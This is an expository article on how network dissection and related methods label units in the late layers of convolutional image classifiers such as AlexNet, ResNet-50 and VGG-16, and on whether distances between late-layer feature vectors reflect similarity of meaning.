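# Semantic features in the late layers of convolutional networks, and what they imply for distances in feature space

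## Layers, units and distances in an image classifier

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image through a stack of layers, most of which apply small pattern-matching filters at every position of their input. Researchers used such networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s, and since 2012 they have used them to sort photographs into hundreds of categories. After training, some of the filters respond to things that people have names for, such as dogs, wheels or snow, and most of those that respond to whole objects are in the last convolutional layers. Many researchers therefore compare images by their late-layer activations, expecting images that produce similar numbers there to be similar in meaning. Whether they are right depends partly on which layer the numbers come from and how they compare them.

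Two networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, appear often in this literature. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It won the 2012 ImageNet competition, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 classes after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet-50 as part of a family of much deeper networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*.

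Many leading vision models are now transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information between every pair of patches. Transformers came to dominate the leaderboards for object detection, according to *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), but they do less well with little training data, and convolutional networks remain common on small devices because they are fast and use little energy. The deep-learning accelerators in such devices are also still built mainly for convolution, according to *Edge Physical AI Deployment of Vision Transformers on Heterogeneous Edge GPU* (2026). Scientists still use the older networks for specialised jobs. In *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), ResNet-50 did best of four convolutional networks at identifying star clusters in the Andromeda galaxy.

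### From pixels to classes

AlexNet takes in a photograph as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 weights, or 363 numbers. The network lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the colour value beneath it and adds up the products, replacing a negative sum with zero. The result is high where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern. The filter then moves four pixels along and the calculation repeats, until it has produced a grid of 55 × 55 numbers called the filter's activation map. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a filter specialised in circles will respond to circles wherever they occur, to take an example from *Exposing Computer Generated Images by Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017).

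*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which set out a method for matching units with named concepts, calls a filter of this kind a convolutional unit. Units in the second layer take the first layer's activation maps as input, so they can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. With each further layer, a unit's value depends on a larger patch of the original photograph. After some layers, AlexNet also shrinks the maps by max-pooling, in which a 3 × 3 window moves across each map in steps of two and keeps only the largest value inside it. Pooling makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the object in the frame.

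AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, conv5, has 256 units, each with a 13 × 13 activation map. Another round of pooling reduces each map to 6 × 6, leaving 9,216 numbers. These go into a fully connected layer of 4,096 units. Each unit has its own weight for each of the 9,216 numbers, so it mixes all the conv5 units and positions together, and the spatial grid is lost. This layer has nearly 38 million of the network's about 60 million weights. A second fully connected layer of 4,096 units follows. This is the penultimate layer, and its output is the vector that goes into the final classification layer.

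For each of the 1,000 classes, the classifier multiplies each of the 4,096 incoming numbers by a weight specific to that class and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Weighted sums can only produce flat boundaries between classes, so the penultimate layer must already represent the differences between dog breeds in a form that a weighted sum can use.

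ResNet-50 has 50 layers with weights. It adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, and this shortcut makes such a deep network easier to train. In the architecture that He and colleagues describe, the maps shrink from 112 × 112 after the first layer to 7 × 7 in the last stage, while the number of units grows from 64 to 2,048. The network then averages the 49 values in each map to get one number per unit, and passes these 2,048 numbers directly to a single linear classifier.

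### Which layer is "close to the classifier"

A "late layer", or a "layer close to the classifier", means something different in each of the two networks, but papers often report taking features from one as if it hardly mattered which.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 256 units, each with a 13 × 13 map | 2,048 units, each with a 7 × 7 map |
| Steps from there to the penultimate vector | Max-pooling, then two fully connected layers | Averaging each map |
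| Penultimate vector | 4,096 numbers | 2,048 numbers |

In ResNet-50, each number in the penultimate vector is the average of one unit's activation map. If that unit responds to dogs, the number measures how strongly it responded over the whole image, so a label for the unit also applies to the number. Labels for AlexNet's conv5 units do not carry over in this way, because two fully connected layers mix the units' outputs to produce the 4,096 penultimate numbers. Bau and colleagues scored only convolutional units, so their conv5 results concern a layer two layers before the vector people usually mean by AlexNet's features.

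In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained linear classifiers on activations from three depths of a frozen copy of AlexNet to recognise the object categories in Caltech-101, a collection of photographs. With 30 training images per category, accuracy was 77.1% using the output of the convolutional layers, 84.8% using the first fully connected layer and 83.2% using the second. The first fully connected layer evidently makes the categories easier to separate, but the second, though closer to the network's output, brought no further improvement.

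The choice of layer still matters in recent models. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scores 162 models by how much each one's features recur in the others. When the features came from nine tenths of the way through the network, this score had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the model predicted activity in the object-recognition area of the macaque brain. When they came from the penultimate layer, the correlation was 0.74. A result that holds for one late layer may therefore be considerably weaker for another.

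### Feature vectors and two distances

A feature vector is the list of activations that represents one image at a chosen layer. The penultimate layer's activations already form a list, but a convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each feature map, and there is more than one way to turn these grids into a list. Listing every position in conv5 gives 43,264 numbers, while averaging each map gives 256. With every position included, a dog on the left of the frame and the same dog on the right affect different entries in the list, so the two photographs can be far apart. Averaging largely removes that difference, along with the information about where the dog was.

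Given feature vectors *a* and *b* for two images, the Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

d(a, b) = √( (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … )

The cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors and ignores their lengths:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose a layer has two units, one that responds to dogs and one that responds to snow. Photograph A produces the activations (3, 4), photograph B produces (6, 8) and photograph C produces (4, 3). The Euclidean distance from A to B is √(9 + 16) = 5, and from A to C it is √(1 + 1), about 1.4, so C is nearer to A. The cosine distance from A to B is 1 − 50/(5 × 10) = 0, and from A to C it is 1 − 24/(5 × 5) = 0.04, so B is nearer by this measure. The two measures disagree because B has the same ratio of dog to snow activation as A at twice the strength, while C has A's two activations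 swapped. Neither distance determines which photograph is more like A in meaning, since that depends on what the photographs show.

Euclidean and cosine distance give the same nearest neighbor when every vector is scaled to length 1. A and B both become (0.6, 0.8), C becomes (0.8, 0.6), and the squared Euclidean distance from A to C is 0.08, exactly twice the cosine distance. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) relies on this equivalence in its basic measure, which scales the activations at each position to unit length before taking Euclidean distances. In layers like those described here, cosine distance lies between 0 and 1 because activations are never negative.

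### The inference from units to meaning

Researchers were comparing images by their late features before network dissection. In 2013, Donahue and colleagues released AlexNet's late activations as general-purpose image features. *Image Captioning with Semantically Similar Images* (2015) captioned a new picture by finding its ten nearest neighbours, by cosine distance over 4,096 late activations, and reusing one of their captions.

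Dissection appeared to supply a reason why this should work. The argument has three steps:

1. Units in the late layers match concepts that people can name.
2. The late feature space is therefore organised by meaning.
3. Distance in that space therefore measures how similar two images are in meaning.

The evidence that units match concepts comes from examining them one at a time, whereas a claim about the feature space covers all the units together, including those that match no concept. A claim about distance also depends on the formula chosen to add up the differences between two images across those units.

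Schlagenhauf, Lin and Noack (2022) apply this argument in *Discriminative Feature Learning through Feature Distance Loss*, where they aimed to train five networks to rely on different features of the same image and then combine their results. Citing Bau and colleagues for the view that units in higher layers extract more meaningful features, they used the last convolutional layer of each network and added a training penalty, part cosine and part Euclidean, for pairs of networks with similar activations. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the penalty raised the combined networks' accuracy from 63.5% to 65.2%. But before measuring distances, they summed the maps of all the units in a layer into a single map. The sum shows where in the image a network responded but not which units responded, so it discards the information about concepts that was the reason for choosing the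 layer. Their distances also compare two networks on one image, whereas most uses compare two images in one network. Accuracy did improve, but that is poor evidence that the distance measures meaning.

*SEMASIA* (2026), a large collection of feature vectors from many vision models, takes its vectors from one layer before the classifier. The paper's reason is that the deeper layers have discarded most of the input's detail and kept what matters for the task. It describes the resulting space as one in which proximity encodes similarity.

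Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, fed 100 images each of cats, dogs and cars through ResNet-50 and took the 2,048 numbers before the classifier. They compared these vectors by Euclidean distance, cosine distance and Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for how features vary together within a class. Images of the same kind were closer together than images of different kinds, and cats and dogs were closer to each other than either was to cars. The same held in MobileNetV2, a smaller network. The inference predicts this result, but cats and dogs also look more alike than either looks like a car, so the test cannot separate similarity of meaning from similarity of appearance. All three kinds of object were also among the classes the networks had learned to tell apart.

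Some researchers now define "semantic distance" using the classifier's own weights. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) start from the list of weights that a classifier holds for each class. This list has as many entries as the penultimate vector, so one can treat it as a point in the same space, a sort of prototype of the class. They computed the cosine distance between every pair of classes in five convolutional networks and five transformers, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. Then they pasted objects onto backgrounds taken from photographs of other classes. Across 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as the distance between the object's class and the background's class grew, by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant.

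The steady decline is good evidence that the geometry near the classifier affects what a network gets wrong. It is weaker evidence that this geometry reflects meaning, because the decline did not appear with every measure of semantic distance. When Bersch and colleagues ranked the classes by their positions in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind, or by the distance between text descriptions in a model trained on images and captions, the curves had a different shape. They attribute the decline to how classifiers tell classes apart visually, and say that not every semantic ranking would produce it.

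## How network dissection assigns a concept to a unit

Most of the evidence that late units match nameable concepts comes from network dissection, a method Bau and colleagues published in 2017. Previously, researchers looked through the images that activated a unit most strongly and wrote down what those images seemed to share. Dissection instead calculates how closely the regions where a unit responds overlap with regions people have labelled "dog", "wheel" or "snow". The unit gets the name of the concept with the closest overlap, provided that overlap is close enough.

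### The labelled images

The calculation requires photographs with regions that are already labeled. Bau and colleagues merged five collections into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden), whose concepts fall into six categories.

| Category | Average images per concept | Concepts | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 491 | 584 | ADE and Pascal-Context |
| Scene | 38 | 468 | ADE |
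| Part | 854 | 234 | ADE and Pascal-Part |
| Texture | 140 | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 1,703 | 32 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colour | 59,250 | 11 | Assigned by a program |

A longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), gives the total as 1,197 concepts. The rows add up to 1,376, probably because some words count in more than one category.

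Every concept corresponds to an English word. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Most labels follow the outline of the thing they name, but scene and texture labels cover the whole image.

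### From activation map to label

For each unit, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Pass every Broden image through the trained network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Pool the positions of all these maps and find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of them. This is the unit's threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the resolution of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between neighbouring positions.
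4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask for that image.
5. Compare the masks with the labels for every concept in turn, and compute an overlap score for each.
6. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the area they jointly cover. If M(x) is the unit's mask on image x and L(x) is the set of pixels with the concept's label, then

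IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

where the vertical bars count pixels and both sums run over the data set. Because the areas are added up before the division, a dog that fills the frame counts for more than a dog in the distance. The sums include only images that have at least one label from the concept's own category. Without that rule, a unit that responds to stripes would lose marks on street photographs in which nobody had labelled any textures.

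Each unit has its own threshold because some units produce much larger activations than others. Only 0.5% of a unit's activations exceed its threshold. A map in AlexNet's conv5 has 169 positions, so this is less than one position per image on average. A unit that responds to dogs might exceed its threshold at dozens of positions in a few photographs and at none in the rest.

A unit can score above 0.04 for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues label it with only the highest-scoring one. To describe a whole layer, they count the different concepts among its units' labels and call this the number of unique detectors. Five units with the label "dog" add one to the count. Changing the 0.04 cut-off changed how many detectors they found but not the networks' ranking.

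### What a score of 0.04 means

Suppose a unit's mask covers 0.5% of all pixels and dogs cover 2%. If every marked pixel lies on a dog, the shared area is 0.5% and the joint area is 2%, so the best possible IoU is 0.25. To score 0.04, the unit needs a shared area of about 0.096% of all pixels:

0.096 / (0.5 + 2 − 0.096) ≈ 0.04

About 19% of the unit's marked pixels then lie on dogs, and the mask covers about 5% of the dog pixels. A mask placed at random would share 0.01% of all pixels with dogs and score about 0.004. A unit at the cut-off therefore scores ten times higher than chance, even though about four fifths of its marked pixels lie on something other than dogs. This comparison favors the unit a little, because the chance score is for a concept chosen in advance, while dissection picks the best match from more than a thousand concepts.

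Very large and very small concepts are also at a disadvantage. If a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02% of them cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, even with the greatest possible overlap. The exact limits vary because each category has its own set of images.

Many units score close to the cut-off. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) scored the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, after training on photographs of scenes. The average score for a unit's best label was 0.059. The examples on Bau and colleagues' project page score much higher, with 0.216 for a dog unit and 0.293 for a train unit, both in a ResNet. With the areas assumed above, a score of 0.216 would mean that 89% of the marked pixels fall on dogs. Units called "dog detectors" can therefore differ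 greatly in quality, and a count of detectors does not show these differences.

A unit can also score low and still be a useful detector. One unit in VGG-16, another convolutional network, scored only 0.09 for "airplane". *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used the unit's highest activation in each image to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes. Balanced accuracy, which gives both groups equal weight, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A unit that responds strongly to part of an airplane can indicate that an airplane is present without covering much of it.

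### Whether people agree with the labels

Bau and colleagues checked their labels with paid raters, using an AlexNet trained on Places205, a set of photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Zhou and colleagues give the full procedure. In an earlier study, three people had looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and written a short phrase for what they saw. A unit counted as interpretable if new raters accepted the phrase as valid. For each interpretable unit, raters then saw fifteen images with the activating patches highlighted, along with either the human phrase or the dissection label. They voted on whether the words described most of the patches, without knowing where the words came from.

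| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
| Human phrases judged descriptive | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Dissection labels judged descriptive | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

At conv5, where dissection did best, raters accepted 71% of its labels and 91% of the human phrases. The 71% applies only to the 194 interpretable units, so raters accepted labels for about 138 units, a little over half the layer. At conv1 the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute dissection's poor result there to Broden, whose colours and textures could describe only a minority of the units.

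In some disagreements between raters and dissection, one description named an object and the other a pattern. Raters described one conv4 unit as responding to horizontal lines, while its dissection label was "crosswalk". For another, raters wrote "windows" and the dissection label was the texture "chequered". Both descriptions may fit the same patches, so an object label does not prove that a unit responds to the object rather than to a pattern the object usually has.

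The raters also saw only images that activated the unit strongly, so they could not tell when a label was too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a unit responds only to the dogs and the cat. "Animal" describes every picture that activates the unit, so raters would accept it as readily as "pet". The IoU is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal", because it also counts the three animals that did not activate the unit.

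Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways to score a label. They took the correct labels for units in vision and language models and either deleted half of them at random or added as many wrong ones. A good measure should fall in both cases. IoU fell for about 94% of units after deletions and for nearly all units after additions. The measure that corresponds to the raters' task never fell when wrong labels were added. By this test, network dissection's IoU score is sounder than the human check that Bau and colleagues used to validate it.

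Plain correlation between activation and concept did better than IoU when Oikarinen and colleagues tested both on units with known concepts. They measured how consistently each method ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scored 0.88 and IoU scored 0.81, where 1 is perfect. They suggest that reducing activations to "above threshold" and "below threshold" discards useful information.

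### A segmentation model in place of hand labels

In the 2020 version of dissection, Bau and colleagues replaced Broden with a segmentation model, a network that assigns a label to each pixel, to outline the concepts automatically. This let them score units on validation images from Places365, a larger collection of scenes on which they had also trained the network under study. The model provides 1,825 concepts, including 335 objects and 1,452 parts. Most of the parts are artificial, because the researchers added the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around each object.

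They also raised the share of positions above the threshold from 0.5% to 1% but kept the cut-off at 0.04, so the cut-off is easier to pass. For a concept that covers 2% of the pixels, a unit now needs only about 12% of its marked pixels to fall on the concept, down from 19%, and its score needs to be only six times the chance level. Detector counts from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

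The segmentation model makes many mistakes. Its average IoU against hand labels was 23.4% on objects, 28.8% on parts and 54.2% on materials. When the model misses an airplane, a unit that correctly responds to that airplane gets a lower score. Errors can also raise a unit's score, if the model labels something else as an airplane and the unit responds to it too. The ImageNet test of the airplane unit avoids this problem because people labeled the images, but it covers only one unit.

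In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) described the units of a scene-trained ResNet-18 twice, once with hand-drawn outlines and once with outlines from a newer segmentation model, allowing up to three concepts per description. For the strongest activations, the average IoU was similar, at 0.070 with the hand-drawn outlines and 0.079 with the model's, but the two sets of descriptions had only 56% of their concepts in common. Some differences hardly matter, such as "CD player" in place of "video player". Others arose because neither method had a label for the pattern in the images.

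### Concepts missing from the vocabulary

Network dissection can only label a unit with a concept annotated in its dataset, Broden. Bau and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden would score poorly, even if the concept was obvious to a person. Adding a concept means outlining it by hand in many images.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without the outlines. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, which turns images and words into vectors that are close together when the word fits the image. The method first uses CLIP to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a large set. It then averages the unit's activation map to get one number per image. Finally, it picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations, giving most weight to the images that activate the unit strongly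 and marking down words that would fit almost any image.

To compare CLIP-Dissect with network dissection, Oikarinen and Weng used the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, where the correct label for each unit is the name of its class. For the 267 classes whose names are in Broden, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% and dissection for 44%, using the same images and list of concepts. This test puts dissection at a disadvantage because scene labels cover whole images, so the location of a unit's response doesn't help identify the label. Hidden units have no known correct labels, but in a check of 500 of them, CLIP-Dissect's description was a good match for 65.5%.

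CLIP-Dissect averages a unit's activations over the image, which discards where the unit responds, so it may name the setting when the unit responds to an object in it. But averaging is useful for studying feature distances, because the label describes the same average that goes into ResNet-50's penultimate vector.

La Rosa and Gilpin kept the outlines but let the user choose the concepts, using a segmentation model that accepts any word. The wrong vocabulary can mislead badly, as they showed with a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart. When they used hand-labelled photographs of everyday scenes, some units matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328 and "car" with 0.22, far above the usual cut-off, although neither concept has any role in recognising birds. When they used bird photographs and a list of bird species, colours and parts, people rated the relevance of the descriptions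 at 4.30 out of 5, up from 1.51. A high IoU shows what a unit responds to in a particular set of images, which may have little to do with its function in the network.

### Units that need more than one label

Mu and Andreas extended dissection to combinations of concepts. Their method joins Broden's labels with AND, OR and NOT, and searches for the formula whose region best overlaps the unit's mask. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search, which at each step extends the ten best formulas by one concept, scores the results and keeps the ten best.

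Network dissection labelled one ResNet-18 unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, including baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluding football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label. Another unit matched "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

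Across all 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, because the search can keep a shorter formula if a longer one is no better. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that these units fell into two groups that single labels don't distinguish: 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, and 31% were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some things with no evident connection.

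Beam search can miss the best formula because a poor choice at an early step rules out every formula that a better choice could have led to. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula. For each partial formula, the program calculates the highest IoU that any extension could reach, and discards the formula if another is certain to do better. To keep these limits tight, it separates pixels that have one label from pixels that have several. Overlap on the single-label pixels can be calculated exactly by addition, so only the overlap on the other pixels has to be estimated.

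With Broden's labels and formulas of up to three concepts, beam search missed the best formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The loss in score was small. Among the ResNet units where beam search and the optimal search disagreed, the average IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal formula. But beam search's descriptions could still be misleading. It described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit is inactive for ball pits in dining rooms, even though the images contained none. The optimal formula applied the dining room exclusion only to flowers.

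Compositional explanations, which use formulas, still require outlined images. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for verbal descriptions of units, notes that dissection and compositional explanations apply mainly to convolutional units. Their standard forms therefore cannot handle AlexNet's penultimate layer, which has no activation maps.

### Weaker activations and absent concepts

Dissection labels a unit by the top 0.5% of its activations, but a feature distance uses all of them. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a unit's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each. When La Rosa and Gilpin applied this method to ResNet-18 in 2025 with five ranges and hand-drawn outlines, the average IoU fell from 0.219 for the weakest activations to 0.070 for the strongest.

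High overlap does not mean that weak activations are more meaningful. In the lowest range, the search often returned the same default label, such as "building", for units with no real match. The overlap is probably high because weak activations and buildings both cover much of an image. It is therefore much less clear what a unit's weaker activations represent than what its peaks represent.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit can arise from a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a positive weight from some other source of activation. The images that activate the unit most will not reveal the concept, because they are the least likely to contain it.

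To test for this, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the final layer before the classifier and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG-19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with patches chosen because they activated the unit least. In ResNet-50, the corresponding figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Some drop was to be expected because they selected the patches for low activation, but an inactive patch in one corner would not by itself suppress a response to the rest of the image. Several of the units they looked at responded to one breed of dog and were suppressed by features of a similar breed. For example, a Leonberger's features suppressed a unit important for recognising Border Collies.

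A NOT in a compositional formula means that the unit's mask and the concept's region do not overlap, which can happen without the concept having any effect on the unit. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that Mu and Andreas's method had marked with NOT, activation in VGG-19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same units.

### How stable the labels are

A unit's label may depend on which images are in the test set. To measure this, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, drew 100 random samples of the original images, with replacement, and labelled the same ResNet-50 units on each. For each unit, they listed labels from most to least frequent until the list covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. Dissection gave more consistent and concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, which sometimes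 produced words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that dissection is more consistent because it uses the location of each response.

They also derived how quickly each measure settles as the number of images grows. For IoU, what counts is the number *n* of examples in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. With 95% confidence, the measured score for one concept lies within

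√( ln(40) / 2n )

of its true value. With 1,000 such examples the margin is 0.043, slightly more than dissection's whole cut-off. This is a worst-case figure for independent examples. Dissection has far more pixels than that to work with, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so the real margin is hard to state. It will be widest for rare concepts, and Broden has an average of only 38 images for each scene.

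Yan and colleagues can also guarantee, with a calculable probability, that a unit's list of labels includes the right one, but only if the right concept is in the vocabulary and scores clearly higher than every other concept. No single label in Broden was right for the unit that dissection labeled "bullring", so repeating the test on new samples of images would not have found one.

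## Which concepts appear at which layer

Before network dissection let researchers label units automatically, they knew that some late units respond to objects. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) compares two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 object classes and the other on the 205 kinds of scene in Places205. The scene network had more object detectors, although its training labels named only places such as bedrooms and bookstores.

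### Object detectors found by hand

Zhou and colleagues showed paid workers the 60 images that most activated each unit, cropped to the regions that caused the response. The workers described what the regions had in common, marked any that didn't fit, and chose one of six types for the description, from simple elements and colours up to objects and scenes. The analysis counted only units for which more than 75% of the images fitted the description, which was around 60% of the units in each layer. In both networks, early units responded mostly to colours and simple elements, while objects and scenes became more common in later layers.

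To find the region of an image that affects a unit, the researchers covered one small patch at a time, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. For units in the last convolutional layer, this region averaged 72 pixels across, though the architecture allows up to 195. A region that size covers roughly a tenth of the image, about as much as a piece of furniture in a photograph of a room.

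In the scene network, 115 of the 256 units in this layer did not detect objects. Of the rest, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps. Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp, and the people units responded to figures of different sizes or to people doing different things. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs and several more for dogs' legs and bodies, which reflects the many animals among ImageNet's classes.

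Zhou and colleagues compared two explanations for which objects got detectors in the scene network. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a set of labelled scenes, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it was the most informative clue. A common object that does little to separate the training classes may therefore have few units, and a feature vector from this layer may contain little information about it.

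The network also depended on some of these objects to classify scenes. The researchers removed objects one at a time from correctly classified photographs, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the score least, until the network no longer classified the scene correctly. The bed was still needed in 87% of bedrooms, and the window in 21%.

### The five convolutional layers of AlexNet

The human check of network dissection gives the most detailed count for a single network. In their 2017 account of the method, Zhou and colleagues sorted the units of an AlexNet trained on Places205 by type. The counts for each type include only units whose human description new raters accepted, and the rest are in the row marked "no accepted description".

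| Type of unit | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| No accepted description | 39 | 130 | 137 | 126 | 62 |
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Objects as a share of all units | 2% | 9% | 28% | 33% | 45% |

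In AlexNet, the number of object units rises most between conv2 and conv3, where it reaches 109. It then rises to 127 at conv4 and falls to 114 at conv5. Their share of the layer still increases at conv5 because that layer has only 256 units, while conv3 and conv4 have 384 each. From conv1 to conv5, colour and texture units together fall from 57% of the layer to 14%.

Some of the early object units probably detect things that are easy to recognise by colour or texture, such as sky and grass, which Broden counts as objects. In Bau and colleagues' examples from this network, a conv2 unit is labelled "sky" and a conv3 unit "grass", while beds and cars appear at conv5. In the ImageNet version of AlexNet, dissection labelled one conv1 unit "sky", but people called it "blue".

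Dissection's labels for object units also improve with depth. Raters accepted 57% of them at conv3, 65% at conv4 and 75% at conv5. Multiplying these rates by the counts in the table gives roughly 62, 83 and 86 object units with labels that people accept, so the estimated number still rises slightly from conv4 to conv5.

Even at conv5, 97 of the 256 units responded to a colour or texture or had no accepted description.

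The proportions also depend on the activation threshold used in dissection. Zhou and colleagues relabelled the conv5 units using thresholds that kept between 0.25% and 4% of positions. With looser thresholds, more units matched general concepts such as colours and textures. At the usual 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but with a loose threshold both best matched the colour brown. Feature distances include weak activations, so distances in this layer may reflect colour and texture more than the table suggests.

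### The last layers of VGG-16 and the airplane unit

VGG-16 allows a cleaner comparison between neighbouring layers, because its last three convolutional layers all have 512 units. In 2020, Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts that matched at least one unit in a version trained on the 365 scene categories of Places365.

| | conv5_1 | conv5_3 (last convolutional layer) |
|---|---|---|
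| Object classes | 28 | 51 |
| Parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

The number of object classes nearly doubles over two layers, while the number of parts peaks at conv5_1 and then falls slightly. Layer size cannot explain the difference here. These figures are concept counts from the 2020 version of dissection, whereas the AlexNet table lists unit counts, so the numbers in the two tables are not directly comparable.

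Unit 150 in conv5_3 is the airplane detector whose accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 85.6%. The network's training labels did not specify whether a photograph contained an airplane or where it was. Five of the 365 scene categories related to aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. Photographs in these categories don't always include an airplane, but recognising one evidently helps to identify the category.

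The ImageNet test matters because a unit could score well on scene photographs by responding to tarmac or open sky rather than to airplanes. ImageNet's photographs mostly show a single main object, and none were in the network's training set. Unit 150 still responded much more strongly to airliners and warplanes than to other objects. It makes errors, but it seems to respond to airplanes in more than one kind of picture.

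Object detectors can be most common well before the end of a network. Bau and colleagues also dissected a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, trained to produce images of kitchens. Of its 15 convolutional layers, the fifth matched the most object and part classes, with 19 units for objects and 41 for parts. In both generators and classifiers, object units are most common some distance from the pixels. In a classifier this means near the output, where the layers have to produce a category, but in a generator it means earlier, because the later layers have to produce pixels.

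### Architecture and layer width

Zhou and colleagues examined AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 layer by layer and found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of all four. GoogLeNet is a 2014 network that applies filters of several sizes in parallel, and ResNet-152 is a deeper version of ResNet-50.

Zhou and colleagues counted the unique detectors in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concluded that deeper architectures seem more interpretable.

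However, the ranking mixes the effect of depth with that of layer size. ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer and AlexNet has 256, so ResNet-152 has eight times as many chances to match a new concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their count may favour large networks. When they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG-16 came first. But layer size does not fully explain the ranking, since VGG-16 has fewer units in this layer than GoogLeNet but more unique detectors.

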